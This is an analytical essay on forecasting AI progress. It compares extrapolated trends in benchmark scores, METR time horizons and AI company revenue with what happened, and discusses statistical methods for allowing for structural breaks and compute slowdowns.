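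Farmer and Lafond did not try to model structural breaks, but their forecast errors include the effect of any that occurred. They concluded that breaks do happen, but are not large or frequent enough to prevent useful forecasts. Their forecasts also kept improving as they used longer histories, up to the 16 years they could test properly. If slopes had changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

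For example, they forecast the price of solar panels, which had been falling by about 10% a year and stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their figures imply a median of about $0.15 in 2030, with a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.13. Even with 33 years of data, the forecast leaves a 5% chance that the price in 2030 will be no lower than in 2013.

This is good evidence that cost trends tend to persist, but weaker evidence that they persist through changes of technique, because neither study recorded when techniques changed. Of the 53 technologies, 39 are chemicals or metals, many with fewer than 20 years of data. None improved as fast as AI. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest to improve, fell by a factor of 2.3 a year, while METR's time horizon grew about 3.4-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Faster technologies also had larger shocks. For DNA sequencing, a typical shock was as large as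 the average yearly gain, so error ranges based on solar panels or plastics would probably be too narrow for AI.

### Sudden jumps

AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of AI, looked for cases in which extrapolation failed suddenly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures each jump in progress by how many years early it came. If a trend rises by one unit a year and then gains 50 units at once, the jump counts as 50 years of progress. Jumps of 10 to 100 years are "moderate" and longer ones are "large". A jump is "robust" if the researchers judged that it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

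*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found 88 moderate or large jumps in 38 trends, but many of those trends were too short or noisy for a jump to mean much. Ten events produced large, robust jumps, and 32% of the trends contain at least one. These jumps happened about once in a thousand years in the average trend, but they account for about 14% of all the progress measured.

Six of the ten events clearly came from a new technique: the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the intercontinental missile, nuclear weapons and a ceramic superconductor. Two are borderline. The Pyramid of Djoser was an early colossal stone building, and the George Washington Bridge relied on a new theory of bridge design. The other two, the steamship Great Eastern and Germany's First World War Paris Gun, were mostly much bigger versions of existing machines.

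Some of these jumps were foreseeable. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest liners in 1909. Aeroplanes then got faster much more quickly than ships, but they lacked the range to cross the Atlantic until 1919, when it reached about 1,600 miles and the record speed for the crossing jumped fourfold. Grace argues that someone who tracked rockets separately could have predicted the similar jump from intercontinental missiles. A forecaster who watches only the overall record can miss a rival technique that is improving faster but has not yet crossed the threshold needed to compete.

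Jumps often came with a lasting change in growth rate. Growth rates changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. Epoch AI later found a small jump followed by a steeper trend when reasoning models arrived.

The two AI trends in the study, chess programs and image recognition, had no substantial jumps. Even AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a short trend. But a ten-year threshold is too coarse for AI forecasts. By June 2026, reasoning models were ahead of the old trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about three years of progress at the old pace. A two-year forecast based on that trend would be badly wrong, yet the lead is too small to count even as a moderate jump.

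### Are these the right trends to learn from?

People remember Moore's law because it lasted, but few remember the failed forecast of 28.8 GHz processors. Databases of technology costs may also overrepresent trends that lasted. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find, but only for products whose unit had kept its meaning and which had at least ten years of unbroken records. Farmer and Lafond kept 53 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, whose cost had risen by a factor of two or three. For decades, experts had underestimated the cost of nuclear power in the United States by a factor of about three. A forecaster at the start of a trend doesn't know which of these two groups the technology will end up in.

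AI Impacts had the opposite bias because it chose trends in which people suspected a jump. Grace therefore treats its figure of 32% as at most an upper bound for technology trends in general. Together, the studies suggest that breaks are not the norm but are too common to ignore.

Moore's law may also have lasted because the industry planned for it. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac of IBM, who called it "a set of industry expectations and goals". American chipmakers published their first joint roadmap in 1992, and its international successor, the ITRS (2001), says the early roadmaps guided equipment suppliers and gave researchers clear targets. A company that expects its rivals to double their transistor counts in two years has to invest enough to keep up. As in Lucas's economy, the trend then depends partly on what people expect, and might weaken if they stopped believing in it. But transistor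 counts had been doubling for many years before 1992, and clock speeds fell short of the roadmap's targets. Coordination can help an industry use the options it has, but it can't remove a physical limit.

The lack of a natural unit is harder to answer. Farmer and Lafond say that finding units that keep their meaning is a constant problem even for ordinary products. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same in any year, but televisions change. The choice of measure can also determine whether there was a jump at all. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. This was a huge advance for short messages, but a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The size of a jump also depends on the assumed curve. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic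 one.

AI scores have both problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index has an arbitrary scale, and stretching its upper end would turn a straight line into an accelerating one even though the models hadn't changed. METR measures its time horizon in minutes, but the growth rate still depends on the choice of tasks. The closest equivalent to cost per kilowatt-hour is the falling price of reaching a fixed benchmark score. A forecaster could extend that trend much as Farmer and Lafond extended the trend in solar panel prices. But the price trend covers only tasks that AI can already do, and most AI forecasts are about tasks that it can't do yet.

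## How have forecasts fared when they extended AI trends?

Extending the recent trend has so far predicted AI test scores better than most expert judgement. Forecasters who expected the faster pace of 2024 to fade underestimated progress, while those who expected further acceleration mostly overestimated it. On the economy, however, cautious experts were right that AI would have little visible effect on output or jobs by now.

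### Who was too slow, and by how much

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions by AI researchers, company leaders, the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events). Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

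The table gives the main misses. AI 2027 is a scenario from 2025 in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
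| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of the largest AI company | AI 2027: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

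Most of the misses on capability probably came from hedging between two trends. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between it and the slower one. The faster trend continued, so everyone who hedged this way forecast too little progress. Because these misses probably share a cause, counting them separately overstates the evidence that forecasters are too cautious in general.

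Todd's other mistake was to think in percentage points. Scores follow an S-curve, so going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. On FrontierMath, for example, Todd expected a score of 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, a rise of about 4.2 in the log-odds of a correct answer over four years. The log-odds actually rose by 3.2 in about nine months, as the score went from 40% in late 2025 to 94% in September.

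The general trend could explain most of that apparently sudden breakthrough in mathematics. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, going from 40% to 94% takes about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is roughly a year of progress at the pace since 2024 and almost two years at the earlier pace. FrontierMath's slope may differ. According to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the mathematics version of the index and 166 overall. If the two scales are comparable, its mathematics is only about three months ahead of its overall capability.

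The largest miss was a forecast based on judgement rather than a trend. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about when AI would solve an open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

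Todd had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and producing new insights. Extrapolating a trend could not have given a date either, because nobody knew which FrontierMath score would correspond to solving an open problem. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few people who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

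### The forecasts of the time horizon

Forecasts of time horizons are easier to check because forecasters had explicit trend lines to extend. In August 2025 GPT-5 had a horizon of 25 minutes at 80% success, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. In the same month ryan_greenblatt put the doubling time at 210 days historically and 135 days for 2025. Extended to the end of 2026, the slower rate gives 2.3 hours and the faster one 5.7 hours. Most forecasters predicted 3 hours, close to the slower trend, while Todd predicted 6 hours, almost exactly on the faster one. Models reached 3 hours about four months earlier than the faster trend implied.

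Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast the longest horizon at 50% success that AI would reach by the end of 2026. On 14 January 2026 the record was 4 hours 49 minutes, set by Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra calculated that continuing the trend since 2019 would give somewhat less than 20 hours. Because growth might have sped up, Cotra's median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. The next table extends the same starting point at the three rates METR has published.

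| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 | Date of a 40-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 207 days (since 2019) | 18.5 hours | August 2027 |
| 165 days (since 2023, old tasks) | 26 hours | April 2027 |
| 131 days (since 2023, new tasks) | 40 hours | December 2026 |

METR published the 131-day rate about two weeks after Cotra's forecast. That rate leads to the value that Cotra had given only a 20% chance of being exceeded.

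The forecast looked too low within weeks. On 20 February METR added Claude Opus 4.6 with an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, which the long-run trend would have reached only in late August. The lower end of the confidence interval, 5.3 hours, was barely above the previous record, so Cotra also looked at the individual tasks. The suite had 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people over eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. In March Cotra no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks ten months later, and guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

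METR's update of 20 November suggests that the January forecast was too low and that the March revision may be too high. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon keeps doubling about every 3.6 months. If a work week means 40 hours and GPT-6 Astra reached that horizon in September, another doubling would bring the record to about 80 hours by the end of December.

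This scoring is only approximate. Kinniment and colleagues used longer and more open-ended tasks than those Cotra had in mind. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times are also off by the possible factor of 2.3, the true figure for "40 hours" could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, and it would be unclear whether even the 24-hour forecast was correct.

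Cotra also suspects that the measure stops working at about this length. An hour of debugging is hard to divide among several people, but a month-long software project splits fairly well into parts. If most long projects are collections of shorter tasks, agents that can handle 80 hours of work might make progress on projects of any size. The measured horizon would then rise sharply without a matching jump in ability. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring the time a large team would need instead of the time one person would need, since the two are nearly the same for short tasks but diverge for long ones.

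### Forecasts that the pace would change

Some forecasters used the inputs to AI to predict that a trend's slope would change, rather than extending the trend. So far they have mostly been wrong, with some overestimating progress and others underestimating it.

AI 2027 expected progress to accelerate. A commenter in tdo's thread read its curve as implying a horizon of 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025, but Todd gave a figure of only about 1 hour for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July they raised that estimate to about 75%. At those rates, a year of progress in the scenario takes 16 to 18 months. The forecast was still fairly accurate by the standards of this field, and its revenue figure was too low.

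Reinforcement learning also led some people to expect a jump. Ryan Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments that a large expansion of this training could bring an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Models passed 8 hours about six months later, without any single very large jump.

Others expected growth in reinforcement learning compute to slow. In May 2025 Epoch AI examined how far reasoning models could scale. OpenAI had increased the compute for this training roughly tenfold between o1 and o3. If it kept doing so every few months, reinforcement learning would soon need as much compute as the largest training runs. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. Epoch AI could not tell exactly how close o3 was to this limit, but thought developers might reach it within a year. TechRepublic's *Innovations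 in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* quotes its view that progress in reasoning models "may slow down after this point as well".

Growing tenfold every five months means growing about 250-fold a year, which is four times as fast on a log scale as growing fourfold a year. If capability depended only on the logarithm of the compute used for reinforcement learning, the change from the faster rate to the slower one would have cut the pace of progress by three quarters around May 2026. The early 2026 forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 rested on the same argument, and it included a scenario in which the doubling time of METR's horizon returned to seven months by the end of the year.

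The best scores show no such slowdown. The record on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose at a rate of 14 to 15 points a year between December 2025 and mid-September 2026, about as fast as before. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, which also beat June's record of 162.5, so the rise does not depend on GPT-6 Astra alone. METR's doubling time is still close to three and a half months, although a few slow months at the end would barely change a rate fitted to several years of models.

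Growth in the horizon at 80% success did slow for a while. The horizon was 20 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and about an hour for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, a doubling roughly every six months. A forecaster in February could reasonably have concluded that the predicted slowdown had begun. About two months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, whose horizon was three times as long. Todd noted that Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times larger. An older method, larger-scale pretraining, may therefore have made up for the smaller contribution from reinforcement learning.

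The argument about the ceiling may still be correct. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, so neither company seems to have avoided the ceiling by buying computing much faster than expected. The forecast more likely erred by assuming that slower growth in one input would slow overall growth. Epoch AI had allowed for this, noting that algorithms might keep improving rapidly. The forecast from early 2026 also covers 2027, so the data so far count against an early slowdown but don't rule out a later one.

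### Do the extrapolations describe real work?

Ramez Naam makes the opposite criticism, that extrapolated time horizons are far too long. Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR horizon at 80% success, then divides that horizon by the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time in research at OpenAI or Google. For the same models, Naam gets ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. With the horizons in the AI 2027 scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114.

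The conversion from index to horizon is a weak step. It gave 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September, or 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes. But METR's reported horizon of a 40-hour work week is at 50% success. Horizons at 80% have usually been a quarter to a sixth as long, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the ratio was closer to a fourteenth. This implies a horizon of 3 to 10 hours at 80%, or 14 to 50 times OpenAI's figure. That gap is smaller than 133-fold but still large, and Naam's ratio of 33 for matched models falls in the middle of the range.

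In an addendum, Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that some real tasks are impossible. Impossible tasks shorten an agent's 80% horizon much more than its 50% horizon. Suppose that the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon when every task is possible. If 15% of tasks are instead impossible, whatever their length, the agent has to solve 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, the impossible tasks cut its 80% horizon by another factor of five and its 50% horizon by about a third.

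Comparing horizons at 50% success is therefore fairer. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% horizon is probably just under three hours. METR's 40-hour horizon is about 14 times as long.

Much of the remaining gap could come from differences in how well people know the project. METR times people who are new to a project, and warns that they probably take longer than professionals would in their own jobs. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to researchers who know the project well, a difference of that size could explain most or all of a 14-fold gap.

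Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Its lead appears small on public benchmarks. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 167 for software engineering and GPT-6 Astra 164, a difference that corresponds to a horizon about 1.5 times as long. The gap may be wider on real work. When Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own staff, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two are roughly tied on the index, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. But none of the six met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, which supports Naam's main point.

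Even within software, an AI agent's time horizon depends enormously on the task and the required success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 for programming work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. For the same kind of work at 90% success, it predicts horizons of hours or days. METR likewise expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work. METR's measurements could therefore be right despite a 33-fold gap, but anyone who used them to predict when AI could take over ordinary research tasks would have been much too early.

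How early such a forecast would be depends on how fast horizons in real work grow. If they also doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of 18 months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, but the evidence covers only four months (June to October). If the difference in growth persists for another year, extrapolating METR's horizon will be a poor way to forecast real work, however well it predicts METR's own next measurement.

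### Where judgement did better

Revenue data favour extrapolation, at least over the superforecasters. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached an annual rate of $100 billion in July 2026. If it had been growing 8-fold a year, as Todd estimated in spring, it was about $35 billion at the end of 2025. The $90 billion that the superforecasters predicted therefore implied about 2.5-fold growth in 2026, less than in 2024 (3.2-fold) or 2025 (4.7-fold). Repeating either year's growth would have given between $110 billion and $170 billion. Todd's median of $225 billion assumed faster growth than in either year, and he now thinks it may be too high.

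Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now. Someone who had extended the trend in METR's time horizon to a work week, and inferred that AI would be replacing large numbers of employees, would have predicted the test result well but been wrong about employment.

Public predictions of milestones have a poor record too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve of the most prominent, five of which had been settled by August. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 came true. The failures included predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Five prominent predictions are hardly a fair sample. The ledger also counts a late success as a miss, whereas Todd looked at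 how late the predicted events were, which is partly why Todd judges company leaders less harshly.

Milestones also leave room for interpretation. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026, and it reported in that final month that it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate, so OpenAI's report can be true even though its agents are 80% reliable only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

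For test scores and time horizons, extrapolating from recent data produced better forecasts than most experts made, but forecasters had to judge which period to extrapolate from. In January 2026, the trend since 2019 was based on many more models than the trend since 2024, and a forecaster who trusted the longer record would have predicted a time horizon of 18.5 hours for the end of the year. Cotra's adjusted forecast of 24 hours was more accurate, and the faster trend since 2024 was more accurate still.

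## How can a forecast allow for the next change of method?

A forecaster can adapt quickly after a trend changes, or assign some probability to a change in advance. Economists have methods for both, but all of them make a forecast less precise if no change occurs. The second approach also needs an estimate of how often trends break, and there is very little data on this for AI.

### Why a shift in the average does the most damage

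When economic forecasts fail badly, the usual reason is that the economy has changed, as Castle, Clements and Hendry argue in *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (2016). A model that was poor to begin with is a much less common reason. A simplified version of their equation explains the difference:

y = θ + β × (z − κ) + noise

Here y is the quantity to forecast and θ is its average. The variable z influences y, κ is the average of z, and β is the strength of the influence. A forecaster who leaves out z or misses a change in β makes larger errors, but they cancel out over time because z − κ averages zero. But if θ changes, which economists call a location shift, every forecast will be wrong in the same direction until the forecaster notices.

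For AI, y can be the yearly gain in capability. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), θ rose in 2024 from about 8 points a year to about 15, so forecasts that kept the old value were too low every year.

One remedy is intercept correction, which adds the latest error to all future forecasts. In June 2026 the trend line for non-reasoning models was about 18 points too low. Adding 18 points would have corrected its level, but the line would still have risen by 6 points a year instead of 14, leaving it 8 points too low a year later. Another remedy, differencing, replaces the old average gain with the most recent one, so it also adapts to the new slope. Castle and colleagues compare these remedies to insurance, because the forecaster accepts larger random errors to avoid a long run of errors in the same direction.

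These devices also rely heavily on the latest measurement, so an error in it has the same effect as a location shift. For example, METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was so imprecise that a forecast based on it could have been wrong by a factor of two to five from the start.

### A long window or a short one

A short history reflects the current regime but contains few observations. Extending it averages out the noise but mixes in earlier regimes. The next table compares short and long histories using the best ECI score at the end of each year, from the data in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

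| Year | Actual gain | Forecast from the previous year alone | Forecast from the average of all earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9.6 | | |
| 2023 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 2024 | 16.5 | 7.2 | 8.4 |
| 2025 | 11.7 | 16.5 | 11.1 |

Both forecasts missed the acceleration in 2024. For 2025, the short window overshot by almost 5 points because 2024 had been exceptional, while the long window was off by less than 1. The long window's accuracy was partly luck, since it averaged two slow years with one very fast one. For 2026, both would have been about 3 points too low, judging by the pace of 14 to 15 points a year up to September. In *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023. A handful of yearly gains can't establish which window is better for AI.

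### Building future breaks into the forecast

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2006), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, use the whole history of a time series without assuming that it all follows one pattern. They treat breaks in the pattern as random events whose frequency and size they can estimate.

The method starts by dividing the past into regimes, each with its own parameters. The statistician tries different numbers of breaks and checks how well the data support each. The statistician also assumes that the regimes' parameters come from a common distribution and estimates its average and spread. The more similar the past regimes were, the more useful they are for predicting the next one.

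The lengths of past regimes also indicate p, the probability that the current regime will survive another period. It survives h periods with probability pʰ. The forecast is then a weighted average:

forecast = P(no break) × forecast from the current regime + P(break) × forecast from a new regime

The statistician draws the new regime's parameters at random from the common distribution. A forecast for next month depends almost entirely on the current regime, but the common distribution gets more weight the further ahead the forecast goes. Because the number of past breaks is also uncertain, the statistician then averages the forecasts over the possible numbers.

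In a 2004 draft, Pesaran and colleagues tested the method on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. They found six breaks between 1947 and 1997, then forecast the following 60 months. The method's typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the full history and 2.00 for one fitted to the latest five years. Interest rates fell sharply after 2000. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate was in the top or bottom 5% of the forecast distribution about two thirds of the time when the forecast ruled out new breaks, and never when it allowed for them.

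This is a favourable test, because all 60 forecasts started from December 1997 and a single fall in interest rates accounts for much of the advantage. Pesaran and colleagues also expect a forecast based only on the current regime to do well if that regime has lasted long enough to measure precisely and a new break is unlikely before the forecast date. For AI, neither condition clearly holds beyond a year or so.

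### An illustration with the capabilities index

AI forecasters often mention breaks in a trend only as a caveat. Ho and colleagues, for example, extended their capability trend to October 2028 and warned that slower growth in its drivers, or AI's own contribution to research, could make the forecast wrong. The following example quantifies such a caveat, using a break rate and break sizes assumed for illustration.

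Suppose the ECI rises by 15 points a year and breaks come at random, once every three years on average. The chance of no break in the next two years is e^(−2/3), or about 0.51. Suppose also that a break, if there is one, comes after one year and is equally likely to double or halve the slope. The last column assumes that 5 points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon.

| Scenario | Probability | Gain in two years | Growth in time horizon |
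|---|---|---|---|
| No break | 0.51 | 30 points | 64-fold |
| Slope doubles after one year | 0.24 | 45 points | 512-fold |
| Slope halves after one year | 0.24 | 22.5 points | 23-fold |

The average gain is about 32 points, only slightly more than the 30 from simple extrapolation, but the range of outcomes is much wider. Extrapolating the 90% interval for the current slope, 13 to 18 points a year, gives a gain of 26 to 36 points over two years. If a break can come at any time in those two years, the gain has about a 40% chance of falling outside that range, even if the current slope is exactly 15 points a year.

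The average also depends on the scale. Measured by time horizon, simple extrapolation gives 64-fold growth, but the average of the three scenarios is about 160-fold because the fastest one pulls it up. A forecaster who reports only an average can therefore make breaks look unimportant or very important by choosing the unit. Reporting the scenarios and their probabilities is better.

Besides doubling or halving, a forecast could plausibly assume that the slope after a break comes from a common distribution, as in the interest-rate forecasts. The two slopes measured so far (8.3 and 15.5) would then suggest an average of about 12, so the next break would be more likely to slow progress than to speed it up. Kurzweil's history of computing suggests the reverse, since growth sped up over successive technologies. Two slopes are far too few to decide between these views.

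### How little one break says about the next

The assumed rate of one break in three years is no better supported. Epoch AI's first analysis of the ECI found one break in four years. If breaks come at random at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from one break every 160 years or so to one every nine months or less. The chance of two years without a break could then be anywhere from 6% to 99%.

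A longer history helps only a little. Someone who counts deep learning, large-scale pretraining and reasoning as three changes since 2010 gets an interval for the rate of such changes from one in 26 years to one in just under two years, and a chance of between 33% and 93% that the next two years will be free of breaks. It is also debatable whether all three should count, because large-scale pretraining was an important change of method but barely changed how fast frontier compute grew. Conversely, a break at a single company, such as Anthropic's in late 2025, may not appear in the industry's trend at all.

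A forecaster can measure how wrong past extrapolations were, as Farmer and Lafond did for older technologies, instead of counting breaks in the trend. Those errors already include the effect of any breaks. But this approach requires many past forecasts, and today's measures of AI capability cover only a few years.

### How one group revised its dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, tries to update its forecasts every quarter. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

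The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's estimates of the current doubling time of METR's time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 months for Daniel Kokotajlo and 4.5 months for Eli Lifland. Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

The group gave three reasons for the shorter doubling time: METR's new set of tasks showed a faster trend, the latest models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, and the group had analysed the existing data further. The new tasks alone shortened METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 5.4 months to 4.3. These figures are very close to the group's old and new estimates, so much of the revision may come from the change of tasks rather than from a change in AI.

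Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon that an automated coder would need at 80% success from three years to one, after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. That model had a horizon of about an hour. At 2,000 working hours a year, reaching three years would take 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old pace and 50 at the new one. Reaching one year would take 44 months at the new pace. By this rough calculation, the shorter doubling time accounts for 19 months of the 25-month reduction.

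But 44 months from February 2026 is October 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median date. The group's model gives earlier dates because it allows growth to speed up as AI takes over more of the research. The forecast already includes this kind of upward break in the trend, and its dates depend heavily on how strong the effect is assumed to be.

In August the group added two other methods, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). One extrapolates revenue. The other extrapolates "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is currently 2, that uplift minus one doubles every 5 months, and that the required uplift is 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028.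 If the current uplift were only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly a lower bound, the same calculation would give spring 2030.

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave almost the same date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that agreement between independent trend lines increases confidence in a forecast, but these three methods are not very independent. The same people chose the parameters for all of them, and Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The methods also share a model of how AI capability will grow. Castle and colleagues recommend combining forecasts because a break may affect different models differently, but a break in the growth of capability would affect all three.

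The group members also adjust the model's output by hand to allow for mistakes they may not have found. This is crude, but it doesn't depend on knowing which assumption will fail. Brendan Halstead, for example, reduced the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. Lifland had similarly moved the median of the group's earlier model for a somewhat stronger milestone from December 2028 to 2030, and now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

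### Could the next break be downward?

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) makes the clearest case for a slowdown. It models METR's time horizons as the result of several technologies, each of which grows more slowly after its own inflection point. In this model, reasoning produced most of the gains of the past two years, and progress will level off soon unless another breakthrough of the same size arrives.

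The paper's curves are judged by how closely they fit past data, which is a weak test with so few models. METR's time horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026, nine months after the paper came out, so the plateau has not begun yet. The paper's question is still the right one. A forecaster who expects the present pace to last for five years should be able to say what will replace reasoning if the gains from it run out, or why they won't run out.

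A shortage of inputs could also slow progress. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023, so growth has halved on a log scale. The 2023 figure includes the surge in demand after ChatGPT, so it may never have been sustainable. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

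AI capabilities began improving faster in 2024, just as growth in chip sales slowed. This is partly because the leading developers can take a growing share of the world's chips. Anthropic and OpenAI are both increasing their compute spending faster than global sales of computing power are growing. This can't continue indefinitely. If a company bought 10% of the world's new computing power and quadrupled its purchases every year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would need the entire supply within five years.

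Money could run short sooner. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course in June 2026 to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Companies can borrow to keep building, but then their investment depends on lenders as well as their own revenue.

The apparent size of the slowdown depends on the measure. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists an analysis from November 2026 in which the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure also reflects memory and the connections between chips. As developers rely more on inference-time compute, a forecaster who counts only arithmetic operations may overestimate the slowdown.

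### Forecasting from inputs or from the trend

If compute does slow down, a forecast from the capability trend will notice only afterwards. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a forecast from inputs instead. They assume that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that developers improve their algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. After a short adjustment period, this gives

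growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

All growth rates are logarithmic. γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. The forecaster doesn't need to know any of the three, because the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth gives their combined effect. If compute growth halves, a horizon doubling time of seven months becomes fourteen.

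To test part of the theory, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The time horizon rose with compute at about the same rate in both, although it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers do not consider this result decisive.

They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, which imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. An AI that completes one-month tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. One that completes them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than the simple trend implies. The harder milestone is delayed longer because more of the progress towards it falls in the slow period.

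This forecast can fail if the method changes, because the ratio comes from data up to 2025. Extending a seven-month doubling time from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes gives about 10 hours by November 2026, even without any slowdown in compute. METR's update that month put the best models at about a work week, much longer than that. The formula also assumes that compute, not labour, limits research, so it leaves out how AI researchers could speed up progress on their own.

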